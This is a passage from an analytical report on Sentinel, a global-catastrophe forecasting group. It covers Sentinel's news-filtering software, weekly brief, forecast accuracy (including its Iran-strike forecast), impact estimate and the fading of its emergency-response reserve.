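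Some early sceptics told Sempere and Sur to stick to foresight and leave the response to others. The cofounders agreed that the response arm was unproven, but wanted to test it because their intuition was that it could be very valuable. They expected a team that did both to move faster, and even one day matters when the possible loss is enormous. The forecasters could tell them which risks were growing, so that they could recruit reservists with the right skills in time. They trusted talented independents more than emergency professionals, whom they suspected of being too used to earthquakes and volcanoes or too sceptical of speculative dangers.

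If a capable organisation already existed, the reservists would mostly try to get it to act sooner. If none did, they would do the work themselves until someone better took over. As an example, Sempere and Sur imagined the first large-scale use of effective AI persuasion, perhaps to trigger a needless evacuation of a city. The forecasters would notice small trial runs. The responders would try to find out who was behind them, and fund engineers to build and deploy software that detects the messages. This is a reasonable plan for a problem that a few programmers can make progress on. Sempere and Sur admitted that any scenario they could write down was, by definition, fairly easy to imagine.

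Kulveit raised a different difficulty in 2022, while discussing Zhang's proposal. He wrote that acting often needs different people from forecasting, and that some of the skills may even be anticorrelated. Another commenter, Alex D, replied that the two were complementary and quoted Zhang's idea of a paired crisis unit. Both can be right, because Kulveit's point is a good reason not to ask forecasters to run an emergency response, but it doesn't rule out two teams in one organisation, which is how Sempere and Sur arranged it.

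Leech's objection is harder to answer. In October 2022, someone asked what ALERT planned to do about nuclear war, which was the most likely cause of mass death on the Samotsvety list. Leech replied that "Great Power stuff is unusually hard to influence from the outside" with research and data alone, though he thought ALERT could perhaps help individuals decide when to leave a city. Sempere has the same doubt about his own team. In a 2024 progress report on Manifund, he wrote that he felt much better about detecting a Chinese invasion of Taiwan days or weeks ahead than about doing anything about it. For wars between major powers, the sceptics who favour foresight alone have a strong case. A small group can do more about pandemics, as VaccinateCA found.

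Joel Becker worried that Sentinel would raise an alarm and nobody would respond, which seems at first to favour pairing early warning with response. He liked security operations centres, which combine monitoring, alarms and response. If outsiders may ignore a warning, it makes sense for Sentinel to have its own responders, provided they are ready to act. A reserve that mostly isn't ready would also leave the alarm unanswered, and it may discourage others from preparing because they assume that someone has the job.

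Becker also doubted that Sempere could make the alarm catch more emergencies while giving fewer false alarms. With the same information, a team that lowers its threshold catches more real emergencies but also raises more false alarms. If it calls out reservists at a 5% chance of catastrophe, and its probabilities are accurate, 19 call-outs in 20 will turn out to be unnecessary. That could still be worthwhile if the twentieth is for a pandemic, but the team would be asking people to drop their jobs each time. Julia Wise, who had tried to coordinate advice on nuclear risk after the invasion of Ukraine, said she had worried both about wasting people's time and about asking for too little of it.

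### How Sentinel compares itself with other organisations

In their 2025 fundraising post, rai and Sempere argued that Sentinel differed from four better-known organisations.

They say Epoch AI and METR track trends and benchmarks in AI, work they call immensely valuable in some futures but "too brittle" in many others. Sentinel instead watches for specific threats as they arise, such as autonomous drones or Reddit reports of AI-induced psychosis. The Forecasting Research Institute studies forecasting methods and polls experts, and its academic publications take months or years. Sentinel works faster and, they suggest, may choose its forecasters better. In 2023, Sempere noted that Samotsvety expected more dramatic change from AI than the institute's forecasters did. It may take decades to resolve the questions that would show which group chose better forecasters on that subject.

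They are most critical of the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios. In their view, reasoning from a theory down to particular events has a poor record when it depends on many conditions, because something outside the model usually intervenes. For instance, public anger about data centres' water use might slow AI down. The warning is fair, but it also applies to Samotsvety's step-by-step nuclear forecasts. A short horizon reduces the problem, because less can intervene, but doesn't remove it.

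### The impact estimate

Rai and Sempere also estimated that, with full funding, Sentinel would avert 3.5 basis points of existential risk, with a range from 0.4 to 11. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so averting 3.5 of them would lower a 10% risk to 9.965%.

For comparison, they divided a total amount of money by a total amount of risk. If $20 billion is available to prevent a 10% risk, which is 1,000 basis points, each basis point has $20 million to pay for it. On a budget of $1.6 million, Sentinel comes out far cheaper:

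| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis points averted | 0.4 | 3.5 | 11 |
| Cost per basis point | $4 million | $457,000 | $145,000 |
| Times cheaper than the benchmark | 5 | 44 | 138 |

Sentinel would miss the benchmark only if it averted less than 0.08 basis points, a fifth of its own low estimate. That margin depends on two round numbers in the benchmark, the money available and the total risk. If $2 billion is available instead of $20 billion, the benchmark falls to $2 million per basis point, and Sentinel would miss it at its low estimate. If the total risk is 1% instead of 10%, the benchmark rises to $200 million per basis point, and almost anything would meet it.

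The amount of risk averted matters more and is much harder to check. Saul Munn, who posted the 2024 memo on the EA Forum, said his main uncertainties included how likely the catastrophes are that Sentinel could do something about, whether it would successfully forecast one, and whether it would then prevent or soften it. The benefit depends on the product of these. Suppose, for illustration, that existential risk is 10% and that Sentinel could give timely warning of a tenth of it. Its warnings would then cover 100 basis points of risk, and they would have to avert 3.5% of that to reach the central estimate. If they averted 0.05%, Sentinel would fall below the benchmark.

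There is hardly any evidence about that last step, which also depends heavily on the response team. The team had no funding in November 2025, although the estimate assumes a full budget. Rai and Sempere themselves wrote that "a big chunk" of Sentinel's impact depends on how people use its forecasts once it detects a catastrophe.

They called the estimate a lower bound in one sense, because it leaves out benefits such as helping readers make sense of the news. But they also said it might be too optimistic because it was their own, and they invited readers to change the assumptions. Sempere had given a similar warning in the 2024 fundraiser on Manifund. The central estimate of $457,000 per basis point implies that $457 million would be enough to eliminate the entire 10% risk. Nobody at Sentinel claims that its work would scale like that, but a rate that implies so low a price is probably too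 optimistic even for the first $1.6 million.

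## How the warning and response teams work and what they have done

Sentinel's warning system starts with software that collects far more news than anyone could read. A language model discards most of it, and a handful of part-time forecasters assign probabilities to what is left. They publish the result as a weekly brief, usually on a Monday. Their job is also to alert the reservists if a catastrophe becomes likely enough, and they decide what counts as likely enough.

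### From news item to forecast

Sempere wrote the first version of the software. It searched the news for a list of keywords, passed the results to a language model and emailed the forecasters anything the model rated as urgent. On Sentinel's history page, he says it started out "ad-hoc, underbaked and overwhelming". By the second half of 2024 it was handling about two million items a week. Sentinel's newsletter page gives the volume only as "millions", so changes in the sources are easier to trace than growth in the total.

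The later software, eye of sauron, looks for events that could kill more than a million people and for precursors of such events, as NunoSempere explains in *Eye of Sauron*. Its sources include Google News, the news database GDELT, Wikipedia's current events page, a Chinese military news site, announcements of weapons sales and the White House's list of presidential actions. A language model filters the stories, and the software groups similar ones. Someone on the team reviews them by hand in a plain text program, with shortcuts for dismissing a whole page and helping to clear out duplicates. The forecasters discuss what remains.

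Broader sources suit an organisation that worries about unforeseen events, because a keyword search finds only what someone thought to list. A model that reads a general feed can find other stories, though it still has to classify an unfamiliar one as dangerous.

Anyone can read the code, but its licence forbids commercial use, so it isn't strictly open source. Sempere considers the code part of Sentinel's "alpha", an investor's word for an edge over competitors.

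By November 2025 the team had built a separate tool for monitoring Twitter and had started on Reddit. Rai and Sempere wanted to follow about 100,000 Reddit forums for early signs of AI incidents, new diseases and social unrest. They estimated that a shallow reading would cost 50 cents per forum, so one pass would cost $50,000, a hundred times Sentinel's monthly bill for such automated services. They were finding that they could use a cheap model for the first pass and an expensive one only for the promising material. By April 2026 the weekly brief linked to public pages showing some intermediate results from both sites.

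In November 2025, Sentinel had five part-time forecasters, who together cost about $85,000 a year. According to rai and Sempere, the forecasters worked below the market rate because they believed in the mission. They were also willing to let software take over some of their work, so they could spend less time scrolling through Twitter and more time deciding what the software should look for.

### The weekly brief

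The forecasters first sent their weekly minutes to a small group of early supporters. Sempere said the minutes were not "the end purpose of the team", but they have since become its main product. In the year to November 2025, the newsletter grew from 552 subscribers to 3,936. It was free to read, but 39 subscribers paid a total of $26,100 a year, or about $670 each. Rai and Sempere listed readers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and in the US government. They also said their forecasters were split about evenly between left and right, which they thought made the warnings more credible to conservative readers.

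A large or well-placed readership doesn't show that anyone acts differently. J. S. Denain, who read every issue, wrote on Manifund in 2024 that the benefit so far had come from learning interesting things, not from making different decisions. Denain expected to hear earlier through Sentinel if bird flu became bad enough to require action. That is a reasonable use for a warning service, but it means most of the brief's value depends on an emergency that hasn't happened yet.

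The brief gives each forecast as a single probability followed by a range, such as "66% (55% to 75%)". According to Sentinel, the probability is the geometric mean of the team's own estimates, and the range runs from the lowest individual estimate to the highest. Sentinel explained this in 2026, after a long-standing reader complained that nobody had. The reader had half believed that the team was collecting the numbers from prediction markets, and didn't know whether the range covered all the estimates or only the middle half.

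That helps, but the type of geometric mean also matters. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 90%. The geometric mean of their probabilities is 30% for the event happening and also 30% for it not happening, which adds up to only 60%. Samotsvety's nuclear forecasts avoided this by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 50% either way, but the reply to the reader didn't mention odds.

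Each brief also has a colour. In 2025 the team used green to mean that it saw no signs of a global catastrophe in the near term. When a reader asked whether yellow referred to the Iran conflict, the team said yes, but added that the codes were "a bit undefined". Sentinel (2026) marked every weekly brief from 7 September to 2 November 2026 yellow, so the colour was little help in judging whether one week was worse than the last.

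The briefs also contain occasional mistakes. Sempere (2026), in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, put the chance of an oil tanker reaching Cuba by the end of April at 12% in the summary of his 23 February brief and at 6.5% further down. The 6.5% figure and its range match the forecast for deadly Iranian cyberattacks in the same issue, so it is probably a copying error. Anyone scoring the forecast would have to choose between the two figures.

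### Mpox and the Brier score

When Sempere and Sur sought donations in 2024, their main example of successful foresight was mpox. They said the team had covered the disease in detail early on and had correctly predicted that the World Health Organization (WHO) would declare the outbreak an international health emergency. Their appeal gave no probability or date for the forecast, so readers can't score it from that account. Predicting an emergency declaration is also easier than noticing an outbreak before the WHO does.

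In November 2025 rai and Sempere reported an overall Brier score of 0.1777 for the team. They also published a calibration chart, which showed how often events happened at each level of forecast probability. They said it was unclear what to compare the score with, because they don't select questions for difficulty.

A forecaster's Brier score depends heavily on how difficult the questions are. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so that 20% predictions come true 20% of the time, the expected Brier score for a forecast of probability p is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for a 50% forecast, 0.16 for a 20% forecast and about 0.02 for a 2% forecast. Sentinel asks about both close calls and remote dangers, and the same forecaster can look mediocre on the former and excellent on the latter.

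Rai and Sempere suggested comparing the team with individual members of Samotsvety, or with Metaculus on AI questions. For the first comparison, Sempere's own score of 0.206 on Good Judgment Open is equivalent to 0.103 on the 0 to 1 scale. If Sentinel used that scale, the team's score is much worse than his, though this is more likely due to different questions than to a loss of skill. Sentinel's score does beat the low standard of 0.25, which anyone could get by always answering 50%.

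### The forecast of a US strike on Iran

In their brief of 23 February 2026, the forecasters considered whether the US would attack Iran. They reported that an American aircraft carrier had entered the Mediterranean on its way to the Middle East and that at least 60 fighter jets were parked at a base in Jordan. F-22 fighters had appeared in Britain for the first time since June 2025, when they had arrived three or four days before the US struck Iran. But talks were due to resume in Geneva that Thursday, and some of President Trump's officials were trying to talk him out of an attack. Trump had hinted that he would decide within ten days, but the forecasters warned against always taking him literally.

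They gave a 38% chance of a US strike by 8 March, 66% by the end of March and 79% by the end of June. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, five days after the brief came out. The financial data company S&P Global gives the same date for the attack.

| Deadline for a US strike | Forecast | Lowest and highest estimates | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | 38% | 25% to 51% | 0.384 |
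| End of March | 66% | 55% to 75% | 0.116 |
| End of June | 79% | 65% to 90% | 0.044 |

The three scores average 0.181, almost the same as the team's overall score. On the shortest deadline, the forecasters did worse than someone who said 50%. If the US hadn't attacked by the end of June, their average would have been 0.401. Because the attack settled all three questions at once, the scores provide very little evidence about whether the team's probabilities are right in general.

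A week later Sempere compared the 66% with 20.5% on Polymarket, a large prediction market, but he probably used the market's price for the wrong deadline. Persian Popoff's *SITUATION REPORT February 22, 2026 22:00 UTC* (2026), from an anonymous site, listed a 20% chance of a strike by 28 February, 57% by the end of March and 67% by the end of June. This is weak evidence by itself, but bne IntelliNews' *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (2026) reported a 13% price for a strike by 27 February, and a price of about 20% fits the end of February much better than the end of March. If Sempere did use the wrong price, Sentinel was ahead of the market by 9 points for the end of March and 12 points for the end of June. That is still a good result, but a much smaller lead than 45 points.

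The forecasters also thought the US did not want a long campaign. Seven weeks after the attack, the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports and the Strait of Hormuz was still largely closed.

The brief had given readers useful notice of the war, but its colour that week was green, and it changed to yellow in the next brief. A team looking for events that could kill a million people may reasonably decide that a probable US strike on Iran doesn't qualify, but anyone who looked only at that week's colour would have learned nothing about a likely strike.

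Sentinel's design also assumes that skilled human forecasters are scarce. Where AI systems can forecast as well as professionals, the team could use software to estimate routine probabilities, while people focus on choosing questions, checking surprising answers and getting someone to act.

### The reservists and the Iran trial of 2024

On its early recruiting page, Sentinel looked for capable, independent people for its response team who could switch quickly to something new, and called them "capable strays". Sempere reasoned that a talented programmer at Google probably has more money and prestige but less freedom to drop everything. He also valued people who could travel at short notice, spoke other languages, knew people in many countries or could manage a team.

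In quiet times, reservists were expected to take part in occasional exercises, either fictional war games or small real emergencies. They were also expected to keep their other commitments flexible, which meant telling the people on their other projects in advance that Sentinel came first in an emergency. When an emergency came, they would drop those projects and start work.

The page gave examples of what the reservists might do. Before the invasion of Ukraine, they could have put people on planes out of the country before the government introduced conscription. If the risk of a world war rose sharply, they could start by stockpiling supplies. If something blocked out much of the world's sunlight, they could help carry out preliminary plans by the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) for turning wood into food. A reservist who is good at evacuating people may be no help with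 making food from wood, and a team of nine can't cover every specialty.

The best test of the design came in April 2024, when Iran attacked Israel with drones and missiles. Sempere says Sentinel had warning a week beforehand and again the day before. Some of the reservists convened, but only during and after the attack, and they took no action. He found the experience useful for learning how to convene the team faster.

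The forecasters gave the response team a week's warning, but the team didn't use the time. It was new, and there may have been nothing useful it could do about an exchange between two governments. Still, Sentinel was built to follow warnings with a response, and that process broke down between the warning and the first meeting. Later that year, Sempere admitted on Manifund that he trusted detection more than response.

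The practical arrangements were also basic. A Manifund commenter called ampdot, whom acquaintances had previously asked to stand by for a response team, wrote that rapid response takes a lot of infrastructure to set up and maintain, and asked to see Sentinel's operational documents. Sur replied that there weren't any yet. The team had the forecasters' minutes and the chat service Slack, which he called "the barebones" of a system for alerting and coordinating people.

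### The retreat from response in 2025

Sentinel put less effort into emergency response in 2025. Rai and Sempere blamed "funding constraints", while Sempere cited funders' preferences in his grant application that year. The two explanations overlap. By November, however, the organisation had partly funded its leadership, software, forecasting and publicity, but not response. Unless donors had restricted all of its money, the cofounders were also choosing to put the other work first.

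They had become dissatisfied with the reserve itself as well. They still liked the idea of people who had agreed in advance to help, but considered their original approach "unnecessarily limiting and not scalable", partly because they had to do the recruiting themselves. They asked donors for four things in its place:

| Proposal | Cost | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Alert system | $130,000 | Development and the first 12 months of operation |
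| Head of emergency response | $150,000 a year | Someone to write plans, run drills and arrange partnerships |
| Rapid deployment fund | $100,000 | A reserve that Sentinel could spend within 24 hours |
| Drills | $45,000 | Three exercises on smaller problems |

Together they come to $425,000 for the first year, a little over a quarter of the $1.6 million budget.

The alert system would be the biggest change to the design. People and organisations could sign up for crisis warnings by text message, phone call, email or messaging app. An AI system would ask volunteers about their skills as they registered, so that Sentinel could quickly find the right people. Sentinel would hold the rapid fund in several currencies and in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value, because even a bank transfer might take too long in some emergencies. The fund could pay for travel, protective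 equipment, genetic sequencing of a new pathogen or contractors such as translators.

Part of the new plan was to persuade other people to act. Rai and Sempere cited *Seeing the Smoke*, an essay in which the blogger Jacob Falkovich urged readers to take COVID-19 seriously. They thought he had helped mainly by using his reputation to give readers permission to worry, more than by giving them new facts about the disease. They hoped Sentinel could use its reputation in the same way. This would make better use of what the organisation already has, since the brief reaches thousands of people and the reserve had about nine members.

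Self-service registration would make it easier to find volunteers, but having many volunteers doesn't guarantee a working team. The original ALERT project had dozens of willing people and never got as far as responding to an emergency. Volunteers who sign up through a form have made a weaker commitment than reservists who have cleared their absence with an employer. The drills, at $15,000 each, would be the cheapest way to find out how many of these volunteers turn up.

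As of July 2026, Sentinel described its response team as "somewhat inactive". Besides the two cofounders, the website listed five people from the 2024 list (Leech, Young, Belenky, Douglas and Bonde) and two new names, Josh Jacobson and David Denkenberger, the ALLFED researcher who did much of the work on feeding people after a loss of sunlight. Nesic, Sapphire and Demarsh were no longer listed. Sur, whose title in 2024 had been Head of Emergency Response, now appeared only under "Leadership". Sentinel said it was looking to hire a technical specialist, forecasters, social media staff and "potentially someone to lead emergency response".
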